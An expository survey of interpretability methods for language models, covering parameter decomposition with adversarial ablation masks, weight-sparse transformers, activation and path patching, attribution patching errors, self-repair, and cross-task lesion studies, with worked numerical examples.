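For each subcomponent at each token position, a separate network estimates a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 means that removing the subcomponent there would change the output, and 0 means that one can remove any fraction of it without effect. The method then tests these estimates by running the model with each subcomponent multiplied by a mask value

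$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

If $g = 1$, the subcomponent stays whole whatever $r$ is. If $g = 0$, then $r$ alone decides how much of it remains.

The training objective has five terms. Two of them penalise any difference between the outputs of the masked model and those of the original, once with $r$ drawn at random and once with $r$ chosen to do the most damage. A third penalises the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents fail to cover. The other two keep the number of important subcomponents low and the subcomponents simple. Over $n$ token positions $t$, they are

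$$L_{\text{few}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}, \qquad L_{\text{simple}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t,c} g_{t,c}^{\,p}\,\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{t'} g_{t',c}^{\,p}\Big).$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings $L_{\text{few}}$ closer to a plain count.

$L_{\text{simple}}$ is necessary because a rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one job. Two unrelated computations, used on different inputs, can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and $L_{\text{few}}$ does not favor separating them. The logarithm in $L_{\text{simple}}$ does, because a subcomponent that matters at 1,000 positions contributes about 9,970 to the sum, while two that matter at 500 positions each contribute about 8,970 together. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they still saw some subcomponents with two apparently unrelated roles.

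Two earlier papers introduced most of these ideas. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025) split a network into components that each had as many parameters as the network itself, which requires too much computation for large models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025) switched to rank-one components and random masks. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models. The main additions in 2026 were $L_{\text{simple}}$ and the adversarial masks.

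### Random and adversarial ablations

Random ablations test only the average case, but the requirement covers every combination of ablations. Suppose that 1,200 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift the score of some token by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so that the shifts cancel in the full network. If we keep a uniformly random fraction of each, the shifts still mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1200/12} = 0.1$. But an ablation that keeps every upward shift and removes every downward one moves the score by 6.

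In practice, an optimiser adjusts $r$ step by step to increase the difference from the original output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. At the end of training, the divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the adversarial masks used in training. It reached 0.93 in evaluation, where the search for damaging masks restarted on each batch of text.

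In a separate test, longer searches did far more damage. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the model's output, so the decomposition satisfies the requirement about sets only approximately.

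A decomposition may not need to survive every search. The 1,200 small shifts could be harmless interference between features in superposition, which we would not normally say the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the evaluation search use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic flaws rather than fit the noise in one text. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model.

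### Subcomponents of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a model with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 were needed at each token position.

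This large simplification makes the model's predictions worse. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 2.71. The error is 2.72 with all the subcomponents in place, but it rises to 2.94 with only those that have some causal importance, which is about the original's error after 12 per cent of its training. The short description therefore omits much of what the model learned late in training.

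The attention results are the most directly relevant to the search for modules because researchers have usually treated a single head as the unit. No query or key subcomponent in the second layer has all its weights in one head. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence by itself, because it comes from the weights, and a subcomponent may have weights in a head where they have no effect.

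Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, it is head 1 of the second layer. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active almost everywhere, interact most strongly at short distances in this head and several others. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. Head 1 is therefore only part of the module for attending to the previous token.

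Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It responds strongly to "was" in "Senator Ensign was living", but its causal importance there is negligible. It is generally important only after words like "it" and "there", as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem". The key subcomponents that match this query respond to just those words. We could not have determined when the model uses the query subcomponent from its own weights or activation.

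### Pronouns and brackets

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions through the whole model. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways.

A search that removed everything else left six components. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six in place, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model, so they are sufficient by the usual definition. They also produce "her" after "The lady lost".

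Under adversarial masks, however, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce "her" on their own, but other parts of the model raise the probability of other words, and the six do not counteract this. A search that included adversarial masks found 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443. For "The prince lost his crown", the same search found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the first set.

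This matters beyond parameter decomposition because researchers often look for the smallest set of parts that can do a task after everything else has been removed. The princess example shows that such a search can return a small set that leaves out most of the computation. The six subcomponents are still informative, since ablating just one of them, in the last layer's attention, changes the full model's top prediction from "her" to "his". They are best understood as the main route within a larger mechanism.

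In the second case, the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols such as ")". The two subcomponents are therefore needed to choose the kind of bracket, while other parts of the model detect that something has to be closed.

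The bracket case also provides a direct check on the two kinds of mask. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant second-layer attention outputs from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they did the same in the 158-subcomponent graph for this prediction, with everything outside the graph also removed, the probability stayed at about 1. Under adversarial masks it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

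### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent really does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o". A blanket rule for colons would not do, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons. They picked a subcomponent in the third layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else. They kept its reading direction $v$ and replaced what it writes:

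$$W' = W + (u_{\text{new}} - u)\,v^{\top},$$

where $u_{\text{new}}$ points along the direction that raises the score of "o" (with its sign reversed, because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons).

The manual edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the same matrix, to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed predictions around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

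Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. Still, it comes closer to a test of selectivity than the pronoun and bracket cases, since they measured the effect on all the other text. It is not a double dissociation because it concerns only one function.

### Other decompositions and larger models

Transcoders are the main alternative to subcomponents. A transcoder is a much wider replacement for an MLP, trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few of its own units active at a time. It is learned from activations, and its units need not correspond to anything in the original weights.

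With the usual training for each method, the subcomponents from parameter decomposition reproduced the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. That comparison favours parameter decomposition because it trains on the final output, while transcoders train layer by layer. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too. In the setting they had been trained for, the best of these transcoders added 0.18 to the prediction error, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the subcomponents.

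But these transcoders had been trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When each layer instead received the output of the transcoders below it, they added about 3 to the error, while the subcomponents added between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. When the researchers allowed more parts, the number of transcoder units in use grew almost in proportion, as broad units split into narrower ones, but the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that the number of subcomponents in use reflects something about the model, not just a setting of the method.

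The identity of the subcomponents is less stable than their number. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. The reading and writing directions taken separately scored about 0.5. Ordinary layer-by-layer transcoders scored up to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, finding a subcomponent in one run does not show that it is the only module for its function.

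A function may also need several subcomponents from different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same token positions. In the bracket case, this joined subcomponents that respond to "<" and come from two layers. The method misses mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, such as the induction circuit.

Scale is another limitation. The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet the helper network that estimates causal importance has more than 500 million weights, calculated from its stated dimensions. A single short prediction involved about 150 subcomponents, and the researchers interpreted only a small part of each graph by hand. They hope to automate this work and to reduce the computation needed by decomposing a model only for a chosen subset of its data.

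### Training networks whose weights can be read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to be easier to interpret. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

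They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over neurons and other small units to find the smallest circuit that still performed well. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall prediction error.

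The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its components and the rest of the network.

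The weights of a sparse model's circuit for closing nested lists made it possible to predict an error in the model's behaviour. The model has to close a list with "]" or "]]", depending on how deeply it is nested. The circuit estimates depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size, because it concerns the behaviour of the intact network on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

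Gao and colleagues removed units by mean ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with its average over the training data. In early experiments they had also tried activation patching between two prompts that differ in one respect. Patching gave better scores, but they found it too lenient because the circuits were incomplete. In one task, for example, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, although the name changes from pair to pair. Patching between them therefore leaves the name intact and cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name forward and uses it to find the variable's type. Mean ablation of that part removes the name, and the model fails the task.

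Mean ablation can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, though Gao and colleagues argue that this should usually hurt performance and so make circuits look larger, not smaller. They tested whether the circuit was necessary, and found that removing it alone from an otherwise intact model severely impaired performance on the task. They did not search for the most damaging combination of ablations outside the circuit, so the princess example is a reason for some caution about the smallest circuits.

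The greater obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense models, and have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

One proposal for existing models is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at every layer. In a first trial, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect.

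## Evidence from replacing activations

Activation patching copies the activation of part of a network from one run into another. It requires only an existing network and two prompts, whereas decomposing a network's weights or making them sparse requires a long training process.

The best-studied example is indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score (logit) minus the wrong name's, before the network converts scores into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56.

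A patching experiment has four steps:

1. Clean run: run the network on the sentence above and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on a similar sentence with a different answer, for instance with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave".
3. Patched run: run the corrupted sentence again, overwrite one part's activation with the stored clean value, and let every later part recompute.
4. Score: work out how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch closed.

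With $m$ for the logit difference, the restoration score is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Mary" minus "John" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is then $(2+1)/(3+1) = 0.75$. Researchers repeat the last two steps for each part they test. The scores need not add up to 1, and a single score can be negative or exceed 1.

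In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to probabilities because each part of the network adds to it more or less directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can mislead when a patch breaks the network. Such a patch might leave both names with equal logits, raising the difference from −1 to 0 and giving a restoration score of 0.25, although the patch restored nothing. Checking each name's logit separately guards against this.

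### What both prompts have in common

Patching detects only parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Some part of the network may represent that the answer has to be a country. Its activation is the same in both runs, so copying it from one to the other changes nothing, even if the network depends on it heavily.

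Choosing what the corrupted prompt changes also makes patching precise. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching with a corrupted prompt about the Louvre identifies the parts of the network that process the landmark, and patching with an Italian version of the clean prompt identifies those that process the language.

Wang and colleagues showed how much the choice of replacement activations matters. GPT-2 small has a few attention heads that detect the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name stood elsewhere, the logit difference dropped by at least 88 per cent of the amount it dropped when they patched the next group of heads in the chain. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8 per cent of that drop. The heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position, so patching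 between prompts with the same positions shows little of their effect.

Using several corrupted prompts addresses this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts with small differences for exploring, and prompts that vary everything in the hypothesis for confirming it. The study of weight-sparse transformers used mean ablation for the same reason.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later part, so a high score does not show whether the head affects the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It changes what one part, the sender, contributes to another, the receiver. First they run the clean prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads held at their clean values, and record the receiver's input. Then they run the clean prompt again, give the receiver this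 recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the last layers, called Name Mover Heads, directly raise the score of the right name by attending to it and copying it. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower that score. Four S-Inhibition Heads act on the queries of the Name Mover Heads and steer their attention away from the repeated name (S stands for the sentence's subject). The S-Inhibition Heads depend on the heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads and reaches 87 per cent of the network's logit difference with all the other heads mean-ablated.

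Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the stream. Giving every path its own copy of the input $x$ turns the network into

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

To test whether $f_1$ relies on the output of $f_0$, one changes $x_3$ to another prompt and leaves the other three copies alone.

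They used this method to check the standard account of the induction circuit in a small two-layer model. They kept the paths that the account mentions and fed different text into all other paths to the induction heads. The account explained only 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the prediction error. Some first-layer heads also attend to their own position and pass on the token there. Including these paths, and dropping some that seemed unnecessary, raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.

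### Attribution patching and its errors

Exact patching takes one run per part for each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for every neuron of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes how fast the output measure $m$ changes with each activation. If a part's activation is $a$ in one run and $a + \delta$ in the other, the estimated effect of the patch is

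$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta.$$

Using a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. Suppose a replacement changes an activation $a$ from 0 to 2, and later layers turn it into a contribution of $a - a^2/4$. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is $1 \times 2 = 2$, but the true effect is $2 - 2^2/4 = 1$.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the expansion,

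$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the slope itself changes. In the example the extra term is −1, which makes the estimate exact. A second backward pass gives this term without computing the whole matrix. Its size relative to the first-order estimate (0.5 in the example) also serves as a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

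Earlier corrections accounted only for the curvature of the patched part itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched part, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Even the second-order formula can overshoot when a change is large, so they also divided the patch into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The errors below are averages over the five parts with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

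| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

In the Pythia model, the one-step correction doubled the error, and on factual recall most of the error remained even after five steps. In such cases, exact patching is almost the only option for the parts that matter.

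These errors can change which parts end up in a circuit. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by exact activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The warning score flagged this head, and the correction moves it to 12th. In a broader test on Pythia-410M, the score with a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. A corrected estimate is at best as good as activation patching and has the same other limits.

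### Restoring a part and removing it

The four steps above restore a part in a corrupted run. An experimenter can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is the resample ablation described earlier. Restoring a part is called denoising and tests whether the part is sufficient, while corrupting it is called noising and tests whether it is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two example networks in which two heads, A and B, feed an output. Either head is enough in the first network, and both are required in the second.

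| | Restore A alone | Remove A alone | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect | Behaviour fails |
| Both heads are required | No effect | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Researchers will miss two redundant heads if they only remove heads one at a time, and two heads that are both required if they only restore heads one at a time.

Restoring also favours late parts of a circuit. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words produces "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean activation already contains the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Removing either one, however, breaks the behaviour. The middle component in the French example scores highly for the same reason as this neuron.

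The gap between the two tests has an exact form. Write $Y(\text{part}, \text{rest})$ for the output when the part and everything that bypasses it are each clean (1) or corrupted (0). Removing the part costs $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$, and restoring it gains $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference the interaction effect:

$$\text{removal} - \text{restoration} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0).$$

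It is negative for the redundant heads in the table and positive for the required ones. It is zero if the effects of the part and the rest of the network are additive.

The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by both tests. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by a single word, the rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.996). For indirect objects, where the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. It fell to 0.15 on the same task in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt. They also examined 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs, which researchers use to check circuit-finding methods. In 99 of these the interaction was always practically zero, so a method can do well on them without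 accounting for it.

Both rankings missed heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit. One Name Mover Head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), ranked first by restoration, with an effect of 2.575 on the logit difference. Removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294, ranking it 12th. All nine heads that handle repetition ranked in the top 26 by removal, but restoring any one of them did almost nothing, because the corrupted sentence has three different names and so contains no repetition for the other heads to use.

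### Self-repair

Redundancy can also appear only after components are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by just 5 per cent. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that dropout during training caused this compensation, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed the same kind of compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout.

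The repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent from that work, so removing a head that contributes 1 to the logit difference would lower it by only about 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports ablating heads one at a time in several models, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was also imperfect.

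Spare copies don't account for all of the repair that follows the loss of the Name Mover Heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of it to the two negative heads. These heads normally lower the model's score for the correct name, and they lower it less once the Name Mover Heads are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one of them starts to raise it. They also found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads contribute about as much before the removal as after it. Another backup head, L10H2, does behave like a reserve, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

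Researchers can reveal self-repair by removing groups of parts together, or by using path patching to measure a head's direct effect on the output while holding later heads fixed. Wang and colleagues also proposed a completeness test, which compares the circuit on its own with the full network after the same set of heads is removed from both. If the network still works and the circuit doesn't, the circuit is missing parts that can compensate for the removed heads. Their circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

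Part of the damage from removing a circuit can come from what the remaining heads do without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when they removed the 26 heads of the circuit, but by only 3.68 when they removed all 144 heads. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is missing.

### States the network would never produce

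A patched activation comes from a real run, but the rest of the network is in a different state, so the patch combines values that may never occur together. Only replacing the entire residual stream at some layer, at every position, avoids this, but that reproduces the clean run from that layer on and so can't show which part of the stream is responsible for an effect.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing activations can move them outside the region a network naturally produces. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough patches will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers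 also measured three methods in use, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a learned dictionary of features), and swapping learned subspaces.

This can make a false explanation look right. In one of their constructed networks, three neurons feed a sum, and a positive sum means class A. The third neuron computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs zero when the result is not positive. The natural activations are:

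| | $h$ | Third neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But the first two neurons are inactive and the answer comes entirely from the third, which no natural input activates, so the intervention works through a pathway that the network does not use on natural inputs.

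A patch may also leave the answer unchanged on the tested prompts but change it on others. However, an unnatural activation does no harm if the directions in which it is unnatural don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a patch is good enough depends on the claim being tested. The same patch might be good enough to show that a layer affects the choice between A and B, but not to show which neurons determine that choice.

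Their partial remedy, for methods that learn which subspace to swap, is to add a penalty during learning that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended content. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance between the patched activations and the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99 per cent of the swaps still had the intended effect. The learned subspaces also worked better on classes outside the training set. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without reducing accuracy. However, a hidden pathway could still be active despite the smaller distance.

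Patching whole heads involves no such learning step to adjust, but it helps to use similar prompts and repeat the patch in many contexts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zero and mean ablation take a network even further from states it can actually reach.

### Interactions that single-site patching misses

Circuit descriptions often reuse the effect of one head to predict what happens when another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether this reuse is justified.

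Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Both are 0 in the clean run, and B always recomputes to $b = a$. Patching A to 1 gives the state (1, 1), and patching B to 1 gives (0, 1). Now compare two possible mechanisms for the output:

$$y = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = b + 3a(b-a).$$

The extra term is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, and single patches can only reach states where one of these holds. If we change A to 1 and hold B at 0, the first mechanism gives 0 and the second gives −3.

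Single patches leave a larger share of the formula undetermined as the number of heads grows. For two heads, a polynomial of degree up to three has 10 coefficients, and single patches leave 30 per cent of the dimensions of this coefficient space undetermined. For five heads, it has 56 coefficients, and 71.4 per cent of the dimensions are undetermined. These figures assume idealised linear connections between the heads. If the connection is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, single patches give at least some information about every polynomial term.

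Real networks are less extreme. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. In every run, patching a single site could detect at least part of an interaction of this kind. But in 171 runs, patching both sites together would make the mean-square signal from the interaction predicted from the connection more than ten times as large. These results describe what an experiment could detect, and do not show that the networks contain such interactions.

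The remedy is to run the missing combinations. With $u$ and $v$ for replacement outputs of A and B, and 0 for their clean outputs,

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

Kadu and colleagues measured how much the effect of Name Mover Heads changes after S-Inhibition Heads have changed. In the median run, the difference was 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover Head's typical effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its two criteria for a small effect in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with unrelated heads failed because most of those heads' values were too close to numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

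This result is compatible with the large interaction for L9H9 because the two were measured differently. The L9H9 figure compares the head with everything that bypasses it, with later heads free to respond. Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition Head and manually fixed the Name Mover Head's output, so their result leaves out the main route between the two, by which S-Inhibition Heads change where Name Mover Heads attend.

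### What a positive or a null result licenses

If restoring a part brings the behaviour back, its activation carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. Patching the part's output doesn't show whether the part computed that difference or received it from earlier parts. If removing a part breaks the behaviour, the network relies on what the part carries, at least on these prompts and with the rest of the network intact. Neither result shows that the part is a functional module, because a test on one task doesn't measure whether the part is selective for that task.

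A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If restoring a part has no effect, the part is not enough by itself, but it may be one of several that are all required. If removing it has no effect, the network can work without it, perhaps because a second part does the same job or a later one compensates. If the part's activation barely differs between the two prompts, the experiment has not tested the part at all. This is easy to check from the stored activations.

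Before concluding that a part plays no role in a behaviour, one would want null results from patching it in both directions, on several kinds of corrupted prompt, and together with its likely partners. A low score from attribution patching alone is not enough, as the head ranked 27th shows.

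## Evidence from outputs: which abilities fail together

To test whether a part of a network is selective, researchers need the network's scores on many tasks before and after they disturb that part. These scores show which tasks depend on the part and which don't.

Test scores cannot locate an ability unless someone also intervenes inside the network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on pairs of similar questions with different answers. The model got both right in 77 per cent of the pairs about grammar and word meaning, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those that required reasoning. A network can therefore learn grammar without learning to reason. The scores do not show whether a larger network that has learned both uses the same neurons for them. Scores for two abilities may also fall together for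 a trivial reason, for example because further training has made a model ignore the answer format that both tests require.

### Cross-task ablation

The standard design combines a battery of tasks with an intervention. Researchers find the most important part for one task (the source), ablate it, and test the network on the other tasks (the targets). Repeating this for every source fills a table with the entries

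$$\Delta_{s \to t} = \mathrm{acc}_t(\text{intact}) - \mathrm{acc}_t(\text{part found on } s \text{ ablated}).$$

A row shows which abilities suffer without the part found on task $s$, and a column shows which lesions impair task $t$.

Removing any thousand neurons may do some harm, so the design also needs a control that removes a random set of the same size. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one that lacks selected parameters and one that lacks random ones. It also spreads the selected parameters proportionally across the layers, because otherwise the effect might only reflect damage to one critical layer.

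Two lesions could leave a model with the same accuracy but cause different kinds of errors, so it helps to use several metrics. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) scores the text of damaged models for symptoms of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Lesions to the MLPs led to vague content, short or formulaic strings and drift from the prompt, while lesions to attention produced a different profile of symptoms.

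### Harder tasks fail first

A part can look selective merely because one task is harder than another. Suppose that each answer has a margin, the right answer's score minus the best wrong answer's, and that the network is correct when the margin is positive. On an easy grammar task the margins range evenly from 1 to 5, and on long division from −1 to 3. Suppose also that ablating any thousand neurons lowers every margin by 1, whatever the task. The (invented) accuracies are then:

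| | Grammar | Long division |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 neurons found on long division ablated | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 random neurons ablated | 100% | 50% |

Without the last row, the neurons found using long division would look like a division module. Choosing tasks with equal accuracy before damage does not solve the problem. A task with margins from just above 0 to 4 also starts at 100 per cent accuracy, but the same damage lowers its accuracy to 75 per cent.

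Removing random neurons is a fairly weak control, however, because most neurons may do little on any task. The neurons that matter for long division may affect all tasks, in which case removing them would do more damage than removing random ones, even though they aren't specific to division. A stricter control is to remove an equal-sized set of neurons identified on another task. This makes it possible to test for a double dissociation, in which removing each set harms its own task more than the other.

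### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues applied this stricter control to 46 tasks in four domains, each of which neuroscience associates with its own brain network: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, changing "86 + 15" to "86 + 16" changes the sum, and changing "won" to "lost" in "Ali just won the competition" changes how Ali feels.

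They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. For each model, they kept only the pairs it answered correctly in both versions, and only the tasks where it did so for at least 60 per cent of pairs (guessing would give 25 per cent). They then ranked all MLP neurons by attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate, at the last position before the answer. The top 0.1 per cent for each task was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

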